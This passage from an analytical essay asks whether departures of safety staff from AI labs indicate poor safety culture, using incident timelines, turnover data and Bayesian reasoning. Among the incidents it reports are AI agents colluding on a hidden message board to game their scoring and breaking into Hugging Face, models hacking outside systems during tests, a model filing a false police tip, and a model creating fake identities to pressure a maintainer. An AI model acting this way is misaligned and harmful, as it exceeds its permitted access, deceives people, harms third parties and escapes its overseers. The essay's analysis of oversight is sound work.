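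OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is the hardest case to interpret. The company told CBS News that they had violated its policies and broken "the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) says they allegedly gave confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. It found no statement from the researchers in the coverage. OpenAI did not disclose what the information was.

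Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, argued that this was the crucial detail. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that he did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. The dismissals would suggest that OpenAI takes security seriously if the three shared details that would help someone steal a model, but nearly the opposite if they shared worrying test results that the company had kept quiet.

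Whatever the truth, other safety staff at OpenAI may now be more careful about talking to outsiders. If so, future problems would be less likely to become public, and the company might look safer than it is.

Investors were eager to fund AI companies in 2025 and 2026, so well-known people had good reason to leave even a lab they admired and start their own. Such a departure is therefore weak evidence about safety unless the founder gives a safety reason. Some founders have more than one reason. Anthropic's founders, for example, left to start a company and also objected to how OpenAI was developing AI. In such cases, outsiders have to decide which reason is evidence about the lab's safety culture.

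### Robinson's argument

Robinson's resignation deserves more attention than most because of what his job let him see. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the work on safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks, as 爱范儿 notes, so it is informative if he thinks better rules won't be enough.

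He set out his case in The Atlantic on 3 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) gives extracts, from which the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI works by trial and error, which it calls "iterative deployment". It releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards.
2. This method guarantees failures from time to time, and they get bigger as the systems become more capable. Robinson's example was the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
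3. Labs should therefore work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.
4. OpenAI lacked people who knew how to do this. Robinson never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or preventing reactor meltdowns.
5. Staff were too busy "sprinting" to consider large changes, so stronger incentives for safety have to come partly from outside.

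The argument depends most on the second step. Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that nobody can predict everything a new model will do, and that releasing models in stages exposes faults while they are still easy to fix. The nuclear and aviation industries also learned much from their failures. But this defence works only if the failures stay small enough to learn from. Robinson thinks they are growing. Outsiders can test that claim better by checking the public record of incidents than by debating his motives.

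Outsiders can also partly check the fourth step. In a large company, Robinson may not have met the colleagues who came from high-hazard industries. Journalists could search public career histories to see how many of OpenAI's safety staff came from those industries, and whether the number rises.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was strengthening security in its research and testing environments, expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. He also said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and OpenAI had in fact recently paused some training. But in the extracts Bot Mutiny quotes, Pusateri doesn't dispute that staff were sprinting or that the company lacked people with experience of dangerous industries.

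Some readers questioned Robinson's motives instead. 爱范儿 quotes online commenters who wanted anyone who resigns from an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold, and who joked that people find their moral compass once they are rich. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but insisted that the decision to speak was his own. Wealth makes it easier to be honest as well as to resign, so criticism from a rich former employee is not obviously less reliable than the silence of poorer employees.

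### Anthropic's unusual reply

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately commented on Coxon's resignation, Huamani reported, but some Anthropic staff publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

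In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree", and argues that the two sides never really disagreed about the facts. That seems largely right, since Coxon and Hubinger both thought the danger was real and the preparation inadequate, but differed over whether a worried person should stay.

Seven months earlier, Tech Brew (2026) had reported similar doubts at Anthropic, citing a magazine profile in which a researcher there often wondered whether "maybe we should just stop". So Coxon's departure revealed less about hidden opinion at Anthropic than it would have at a lab where everyone else claimed to be confident. The public replies may be better evidence about the safety climate, since they suggest that at least some staff can voice serious doubts without losing their jobs. But Hubinger is senior,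 and junior employees may not feel as free.

Google gave outsiders much less information. It declined to comment on O'Callahan's resignation and did not immediately respond to questions about Chughtai's, according to 凤凰网.

### What leavers were free to say

Before May 2024, outsiders could learn almost nothing from an OpenAI employee's polite farewell. That month Vox reported that the company had asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

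After the report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the terms. The company removed the terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where OpenAI had made the same promise in return. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its former employees had signed non-disparagement agreements, and promised not to enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

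These changes make it risky to compare 2026 with earlier years. Suppose four safety researchers with serious concerns leave a lab every year. If a gag clause silences three of them, outsiders hear one protest. If the lab drops the clause and three of the next four speak, outsiders hear three, even though the lab is no worse. Such changes probably explain some of the increase in public warnings since 2024, but the rapid progress of AI and the incidents of 2026 also gave people more to warn about.

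Employees who leave forfeit their unvested shares whether or not they criticise the lab, so these shares delay departures more than they restrict speech. According to Mills, new employees at Anthropic had to wait six months for any shares to vest. If someone resigns as soon as the wait is over, an outsider may wrongly attribute the resignation to whatever happened at the lab that week.

Even without a gag clause, vested shares can discourage criticism. Shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation, and a former employee who persuades the public that a lab is dangerous may reduce the value of their own shares. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public. Once staff can sell freely, more of them may leave and more may speak out, even if the lab has not become less safe.

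When a lab ends its non-disparagement terms, former employees can say that it is careless, but confidentiality agreements can still stop them from giving details, except where whistleblower law protects them. This may be one reason why so many resignation letters discuss the fate of humanity rather than specific failures, such as a skipped test. A vague letter therefore doesn't show that its author had nothing specific to report.

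### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to staff at the leading labs. He wrote that he had once played down the dangers, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He asked researchers to consider whether they were doing the same.

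Bengio mainly argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that each company must reach self-improving AI first because its rivals would be less responsible. He also thinks safety researchers now have better places to go, such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio needs staff for LawZero, so he has an interest in persuading people to leave, though he was open about wanting to recruit them.

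He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public. Benton had heard another reason from safety researchers, who feared that less conscientious people would replace them if they quit. A lab that lost these researchers would also lose their knowledge and, like Hirschman's declining school, its best-informed critics.

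Who is right depends largely on whether safety staff can change a lab's decisions. A researcher whose test results could delay a dangerous launch gives up something valuable by leaving, but one whose managers would launch anyway may mostly be making the lab look responsible. Robinson's experience supports Bengio. Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed and fought for a different culture, but thought that he and his colleagues seldom had time even to consider large changes. The answer could easily differ between labs and between roles, so the same advice probably doesn't suit everyone who received it.

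After Bengio's appeal, a safety researcher's resignation gives outsiders weaker evidence that something has gone wrong at that lab, because the researcher may have been persuaded by an argument that applies to every lab. In the earlier example, 30% of labs with a poor safety culture and 20% of labs with a good one lost their head of safety in a given year, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the appeal added ten percentage points to both figures, the ratio would fall to 40/30, or about 1.3.

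Bengio's appeal could make the more careful lab look worse. Suppose one lab has 100 safety staff, another has ten, and one in 20 at each leaves on his advice. The first lab loses five people and the second probably loses one or none. Comparing turnover rates would correct for the labs' sizes, but not for the kind of people each lab hires. A lab that recruits people who care deeply about safety will have a larger share of employees whom Bengio can persuade.

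It has also become harder for outsiders to tell whether people stay at a lab because they trust it. Someone who remains after October 2026 may think the lab is careful, hope to improve it from inside, or have given up. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and kept their heads down, trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

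## Did safety lapses follow the departures?

AI labs had a run of serious safety lapses in 2026, in the same months that many of their safety staff were leaving. Whether the lapses came after the departures depends partly on how one dates the lapses, which can stay hidden for months. The table lists the main lapses that came to light in the second half of 2026.

| When it happened | Lab | What happened | When the public heard |
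|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2026 | Anthropic | A model got into an outside organisation's computers during a test | 9 Sept |
| By April 2026 | Anthropic | Some runs accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which may teach it to hide its thinking | 31 Aug |
| From April 2026 | Anthropic | Models got into three more organisations' computers during tests | 30 July |
| May–July 2026 | OpenAI | Staff missed or didn't act on signs that models were getting out of their test environments | August |
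| July 2026 | OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems | 16–21 July |
| 18 July 2026 | Anthropic | A model sent police an invented tip about a murder | 9 Oct |
| July 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Models acted against real people and organisations during a British government test | 4 Aug |
| Unclear | Meta | A model in development hacked an outside system during a test | Early Aug |
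| Sept 2026 | OpenAI | A research model gained limited internet access | By Nov |

This count is incomplete. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so the absence of Google DeepMind and xAI here doesn't show that they had no lapses. The lack of incidents from 2025 doesn't show that it was a safer year, either. Anthropic, for example, began its large-scale search of old test records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

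### The order of events at OpenAI

Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found about the break-in. OpenAI had given its models difficult hacking tasks in environments that were supposed to be isolated. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

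Much of the following sequence comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- **12 May:** An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents.
- **Late May:** An internal team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff decide that the test can continue, as Axios reports.
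- **Early July:** Joshua Achiam resigns, a few days before the news about Heidecke, according to Gizmodo.
- **10 July:** Wired reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, is leaving (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*).
- **11 July:** Agents start running code on Hugging Face's servers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announces an intrusion by AI agents.
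- **19 July:** OpenAI detects suspicious activity, and connects it with Hugging Face the next day.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its involvement.

OpenAI's staff missed or misjudged the warning signs in May and June, before either exit became public. News of the disaster came 11 days after news that Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving, and Fortune (2026) also placed the departure shortly before the company's confirmation. The attack on Hugging Face began a day after Wired's report, but a day is too short for lost knowledge to explain it. OpenAI also had an interim successor, Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams there, according to Gizmodo.

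There is also no public evidence for the reverse, that the two men left because of the warning signs. OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board, although an internal team had seen agents using it in late May. Heidecke and Achiam may not have known either. If they did, their exits were a symptom of a lapse that had already begun.

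Earlier departures could have contributed. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had closed three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026, the last of which had existed for only 16 months. A larger or more settled safety staff might have understood in May what the agents were doing. But a fully staffed lab can also fail to pass a warning from one team to another. No outsider has published an answer, because METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation.

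More people left after the break-in became public. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, had left by mid-August after less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left in July, according to Axios. David Robinson left in October.

OpenAI also paused some of its work, though the pauses were precautions rather than lapses. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had stopped some training for two weeks and that its largest planned runs of one kind were still on hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

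The September incident is the clearest OpenAI lapse after the July exits. It fits the theory that losing safety leaders does harm, but OpenAI's models had been doing very similar things since May. The company had also tightened its monitoring by September, so it was more likely to notice such behavior.

### The same fault before and after an exit

Anthropic's record offers something close to a natural test of whether safety lapses follow departures. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models got into three organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The earliest incident happened in April 2026, two months after Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research,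 announced his resignation.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, before Sharma's announcement. It involved the same kind of mistake, in a test built by the same outside company. Without this incident, an outsider might have blamed Sharma's departure for the other three, but the departure can't have created a fault that was already there. A more stable team might still have found the fault sooner.

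The date of that disclosure was misleading too. Anthropic published it on 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, but the newly disclosed lapse was about eight months old and Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months.

Growth seems to explain some of Anthropic's other problems better than turnover does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

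At the time, Anthropic had also temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, far more than the number of publicised safety resignations at any lab. Yet the company admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the break-ins happened. Extra staff don't help much if they are working on a different hazard, and outsiders could not have seen the reassignment or the gap from a turnover rate.

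The false police tip is harder to connect with any departure. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On one page, the model filled in a form for tips about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. Anthropic had banned actions such as creating accounts but had not banned submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic's October report also described models exploiting flaws in outside servers and getting around restrictions on paid data. The company stopped giving models live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

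### Did labs that lost more leaders do worse?

The next table compares five labs. The departures are prominent exits from January 2025 to October 2026 by people who had led safety work. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, come from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. A dash doesn't mean that a lab had no lapses.

| Lab | Safety leaders lost | Most serious lapse in the first table | Index, Dec 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
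|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 (Vallone, Achiam, Agarwal, Heidecke, Robinson) | Break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 1 (Sharma) | Four incidents of access to outside systems | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | – | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0 | Access to an outside system | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0 | – | 1.17 | 0.65 |

OpenAI lost the most safety leaders and had the largest known break-in, which fits the view that departures are a warning sign. However, the pattern depends entirely on OpenAI. Meta had a lapse similar to Anthropic's without a prominent safety departure. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), published by the office of US Representative Ted Lieu, Meta also traced its incident to a mistake by an outside testing company. The counts of zero departures are also uncertain, since a lab can lose a safety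 leader without much press coverage.

The size of a break-in also depends on the test that led to it. A fairer comparison would give different labs' models the same task, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came close to doing this by accident. On 28 July, its staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems. They reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge by several models and found ten in which an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

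Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI counted 17 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. If those 43 runs were among the 122, the other models took such actions in only one of 79 runs. OpenAI, which had lost more safety leaders, therefore did better than Anthropic on this test.

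That result is also weak evidence. It comes from a single challenge, and a less capable or less persistent model may simply have given up earlier. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards, and it accepted that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. Still, the result shows that the ranking of labs can reverse when the measure changes.

Labs' accounts of how serious a lapse was can change too. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it said they also reflected two alignment problems: the models may have explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

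### The AI Safety Index

An outside rating could avoid some of these problems, because it doesn't depend on a few dramatic events. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven experts graded the companies, each covering the areas they knew. They could weight the indicators in each area as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

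None of the 37 indicators is staff turnover, but several overlap with staffing:

- **Reporting culture:** whether employees feel safe raising concerns, judged partly from leaders' behaviour and past incidents. A researcher who resigns and describes being ignored could lower this grade directly.
- **Risk governance:** whether the company has clear responsibility for risks, independent oversight and a culture that favours safety.
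- **Safety research:** how much relevant work the company publishes, which may fall when researchers leave.

So if labs with more departures had lower grades, part of the reason could be that the graders had read about the departures.

The two labs that lost safety leaders have the highest scores of the five, and xAI, which had no prominent safety departures, has the lowest. xAI may have had few safety leaders to lose, since the reviewers saw "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there.

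Changes in the scores don't match the departures either. Between the two editions, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and lost Andrea Vallone, but its score fell by only 0.03. That was enough to turn a C+ into a C, so the letter grades exaggerate the change. xAI's score fell by 0.52. Some of these changes may have little to do with safety, since the institute added indicators on incidents and military use, and xAI for the first time didn't return the institute's company survey.

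The July edition can't show the effect of the summer's exits because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. It is more useful as a prediction, though its record is mixed. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment about a month before OpenAI's agents broke out during a risk assessment. But it also advised the company to evaluate the risks of using models internally before using them widely, and an internal model was mainly responsible for the break-in. The institute says its focus on observable practices may undervalue safety culture, which is what outsiders hope to infer from departures.

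### Lapses that nobody looked for

Many of the lapses in the first table became public only because someone searched for them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The review missed the January incident, so Anthropic widened it to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

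These incidents also happened mostly during safety tests. A lab that never tests whether its models can hack can't report a model escaping from such a test. Incident counts therefore partly measure how much a lab tests and publishes. Labs with more safety staff probably do more of both, and they also have more safety staff who can leave.

Better models are another shared cause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed break-ins within about three weeks, although their staffing histories were quite different. Models had become capable enough to get into real systems, and the labs' test environments had not kept up. But more capable models don't always behave worse. In Anthropic's first three incidents, only the newest model stopped when it realised its target was real.

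One can also easily get the answer one wants by choosing the definition of "lapse". Future of Life Institute reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development unilaterally if danger approached. If that counts as a lapse, the four labs are equal on this measure, regardless of who left. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first submitting it to AISI, the first time it had released a model without doing so. That would be a lapse if Anthropic had promised to submit every model, and otherwise a change of practice that some people dislike.

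The choice of time period matters just as much. OpenAI lost a well-known safety researcher or closed a safety team in May, October and November 2024, in late 2025 and in February 2026. The six-month periods after those events cover roughly three-quarters of the time from May 2024 to early July 2026. A lapse on a randomly chosen day would therefore probably fall within six months after one of these events, even if the two were unrelated.

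There is little evidence that departures come before lapses. In the two best-documented cases, the underlying failures began before the exits that outsiders might have blamed for them. There is better evidence that lapses come before departures, since Robinson and Joe Benton both mentioned OpenAI's break-in when explaining their concerns, though neither gave it as the only reason for leaving.

This evidence doesn't rule out a modest effect of departures on safety. To detect one, researchers would need to decide in advance which exits and lapses to count and how long to wait, and labs would need to record incidents consistently. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. If the investigations also recorded who was responsible for the failed safeguard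 and how long that person had been in the job, researchers could test the link with departures directly.

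## How far should a departure change an outsider's estimate?

Until investigators collect records like those, an outsider has to start from how many people leave an AI lab in an ordinary quarter. Without that base rate, they can't tell whether four resignations from a safety team are unusual.

### How many people leave in an ordinary year

Labs don't have to publish turnover rates, so the available figures come from online career profiles, mostly on LinkedIn. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used these profiles to count how many of the people who joined each of four companies in a given period still listed that company as their employer two years later. Zeki Data, a British firm, counted how many people the labs hired into research and advanced engineering jobs for each one who left. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) published the results in August.

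| Lab | Still there after two years | Equivalent yearly loss | Hires per exit | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) | – |

The first two columns of figures use SignalFire's data, and the yearly loss assumes that people are equally likely to leave in their first and second years. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that the data cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, who decided whether to stay or leave well before the incidents of 2026. Meta's figure is for the whole company because its AI staff don't have a separate employer page on LinkedIn. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new.

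Zeki's figures are more recent but easier to misread, because the ratio of hires to exits depends on hiring as much as on leaving. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, which could be because more people left, the lab hired fewer, or both.

We can estimate turnover by combining the ratio of hires to departures with the growth rate. Suppose OpenAI starts a year with 100 researchers and engineers and ends it with 197. If it hires 5.7 people for each one who leaves, about 21 must have left, which is 14% of the average headcount. The same calculation gives about 4% for Anthropic. Both figures are approximate because the ratios are for 2025 and the growth rates seem to be averages over several years. DeepMind's ratio has changed too much for this calculation to work.

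Other technology companies lose people at similar rates. SignalFire (2026) estimates yearly attrition of about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales and design staff across 12 large companies. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) reports that just over 52% of engineers at major technology companies stayed for four years, equivalent to losing about 15% a year.

Career profiles are much worse evidence than the payroll records that American nursing homes file. Someone who leaves a lab in August may not update their profile until they start a new job in November, so data for the most recent quarter tend to undercount departures. Some people never give full dates. The title "member of technical staff" can describe someone who trains models or someone who tests whether the models are dangerous, and an outsider often can't tell which. Zeki also excludes managers and executives,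 so the loss of a head of safety would not affect its figures.

The most serious gap is that outsiders seldom know how many people work on safety at a lab. They may be able to name four who left, but they can't work out a turnover rate without knowing whether the team had 20 members or 100.

### Growth and share sales

Fast growth can make a lab look unstable even if nobody leaves. Suppose a lab grows from 1,000 staff in January to 2,000 in December, with no departures. Half of the December staff have been there for less than a year, and the share will be at least half every year that the lab doubles its headcount. If 100 of the original staff leave and are replaced, the number of newcomers rises to 1,100, or 55%.

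Anthropic grew even faster than that in 2024. Its American retirement plan had 273 active members at the start of the year and 870 at the end, according to its filing in the Department of Labor's *Annual Return/Report of Employee Benefit Plan* (2025). At least 597 of the 870, or 69%, must have joined during the year. Only 26 former employees were still in the plan in December, though this leaves out anyone who had moved their savings elsewhere.

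Some measures of turnover would greatly overstate it at such a company. For example, Shen, McGarry and Gandhi's nursing home measure counts people hired in the previous 90 days. At a lab that doubles its staff every year, about 16% of staff would be that new even if nobody left, slightly more than the average among nursing staff. The newcomers' inexperience may still be a risk, but their arrival doesn't mean that other people left.

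Growth also increases the number of exits. If a safety team grows from 40 people to 80 and its turnover stays at 15%, it will lose 12 people a year instead of 6. A lab could therefore make headlines for a record number of departures even though each employee is no more likely to leave than before.

The timing of pay can make departures cluster, much as workers at the Chinese phone factory tended to quit just after payday. Fortune (2026) reports that Google and Meta have offered AI researchers shares that vest unusually fast, so some researchers can sell them within months. Private companies sometimes arrange for staff to sell shares to investors, and anyone who was waiting for the money can then afford to leave.

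A stock market listing can have a larger effect because it affects nearly all employees at once. Anthropic's shares began trading on 18 November 2026, and Palazzolo pointed out in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many employees were about to become millionaires. But insiders usually have to wait for a lock-up to end before they can sell all their shares. Two days after trading began, they still had billions of shares locked up, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

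If a lock-up lasted six months, an outsider should expect more resignations than usual in the following summer, regardless of the lab's safety culture. The company's rules could spread those resignations out. Before the listing, Anthropic was considering whether to make employees sell shares on preset schedules, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*.

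Other exits are personal. Lilian Weng left the AI start-up Thinking Machines in mid-2026, saying that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

### How often chance produces a cluster

Chance fairly often produces clusters of exits that look like a pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has a safety team of 40 and loses 15% of it each year, which is close to the rates above. The team loses six people a year on average, or 1.5 a quarter.

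If people decide to leave independently of one another and at a steady average rate, the number of exits in a quarter follows the Poisson distribution. For a team of 40 that loses an average of 1.5 people a quarter, the chances of zero, one, two and three exits are about 22%, 33%, 25% and 13%, which leaves a 6.6% chance of four or more. So even at a lab where nothing has changed, at least a tenth of the team will leave in a single quarter about once every four years.

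Journalists watch several labs, so they are much more likely to see a cluster at one of them. Five such labs have 20 quarters between them in a year. The chance that none of the 20 has four or more exits is 0.934 to the 20th power, or about 26%, so the chance of at least one cluster is about 74%. In most years, someone could write a story about an exodus of safety staff from one of five ordinary labs. The real chance of a cluster is higher still, because a journalist can pick any three months, not just a calendar quarter.

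These results depend heavily on the team's size and usual turnover. The table gives the chance of four or more exits in a quarter.

| Safety team | 10% yearly turnover | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 40 people | 1.9% | 6.6% | 14% |
| 100 people | 24% | 52% | 73% |

Four exits in a quarter would be remarkable in a team of 20 but normal in a team of 100. Outsiders don't know how large the teams are, so they can't tell from the number of exits alone whether it is unusual.

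The calculation also assumes that exits are spread evenly over the year. Suppose a vesting date moves half of the 40-person team's six yearly exits into one quarter. The chance of four or more exits in that quarter rises from 6.6% to 35%, even though the yearly total stays the same.

### Which of two labs is less safe?

Investors and job applicants often want to compare labs. Suppose that turnover and poor safety practice have a correlation of 0.2 across labs. This number is also invented, and it is probably generous, since the earlier estimates for departures and lapses were 0.16 and 0.10. Someone picks two labs at random and guesses that the one with higher turnover is less safe. If both quantities follow the usual bell curve, the chance that the guess is right is:

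1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Here r is the correlation, and the arcsine is in radians. The formula can be understood from a chart of many pairs of labs, with the difference in turnover on one axis and the difference in safety on the other. With no correlation, the points fall evenly into the four quarters, and the guess is right half the time. As the correlation rises, more points move into the two quarters where higher turnover goes with worse safety, and the arcsine term gives the size of that shift.

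An investor could compare two labs and guess that the one with higher leadership turnover has the weaker safety culture. If the correlation between turnover and weak safety culture is 0.2, that guess would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be right about 53% of the time. To be right 75% of the time, the investor would need a correlation of about 0.71, far higher than any measured link between turnover and harm in hospitals, nursing homes or trucking.

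A large gap in turnover between the two labs improves the guess only slightly. If one lab has average turnover and the other is in the top 2% or 3%, the guess is right only about 61% of the time. With only a handful of leading labs to compare, an outsider could easily rank most of them wrongly.

### From a departure to a probability

An outsider usually has some estimate of a lab's safety culture before anyone leaves. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine that estimate, called the prior, with new evidence. In its simplest form, the new odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

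Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab's safety practice is poor, which is odds of 30 to 70. Evidence that is twice as likely at a lab with poor practice as at one with good practice changes the odds to 60 to 70, or 46% (60 out of 130). Evidence that is five times as likely changes them to 150 to 70, or 68%. The prior and both likelihood ratios are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI labs.

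If outsiders know only that a head of safety has left, the ratio should probably be below 2. The ratio of 1.5 in the earlier example would raise the outsider's estimate from 30% to 39%. The ratio might be 5 for a detailed account of skipped tests from the person who was supposed to run them. Employees of good labs would seldom give such an account, although a mistaken or aggrieved one could.

To work out an event's ratio, an outsider needs to know how often it happens at poor labs as well as at ordinary ones. If four exits in a quarter would happen only 6.6% of the time at an ordinary lab, that is the chance of the cluster if nothing is wrong. It doesn't imply a 93.4% chance that something is wrong.

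Suppose that good labs have a safety turnover of 15% and poor labs 25%, again with teams of 40. A poor lab then has four or more exits in 24% of quarters, compared with 6.6% for a good lab. The ratio is about 3.7, which raises the outsider's estimate that the lab is poor from 30% to 61%. If poor labs have a turnover of only 18%, the ratio is about 1.7 and the estimate rises to 42%. The same four resignations could therefore be fairly strong or weak evidence, depending on how much more often people leave poor labs. The studies from other industries give little reason to expect a large difference, but none of them covered safety researchers at AI labs.

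The result also depends on the prior, so two reasonable people can agree on how strong the evidence from a resignation is and still disagree about the lab. If the resignation has a likelihood ratio of 2, someone who puts the chance of poor practice at 60% should move to 75%, while someone who starts at 10% should move only to 18%.

A departure should change a forecast of the next safety lapse less than it changes an estimate of the lab's practice. Suppose a lab with poor practice has a 20% chance of a serious lapse in the next year, and a lab with good practice has a 10% chance. If a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that practice is poor, the chance of a lapse is 13%. Raising that 30% to 46% raises the chance of a lapse to about 15%, and raising it to 68% gives 17%. Even strong evidence about a lab's culture may therefore change a forecast of harm by only a few percentage points. A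 departure would change the forecast more if poor practice multiplied the risk by ten instead of two.

### Several exits over one dispute

When three people resign, applying the ratio three times is correct only if each person left independently of the others. In that case, a ratio of 2 for each would give a combined ratio of 8, and the outsider's estimate would rise from 30% to 77%.

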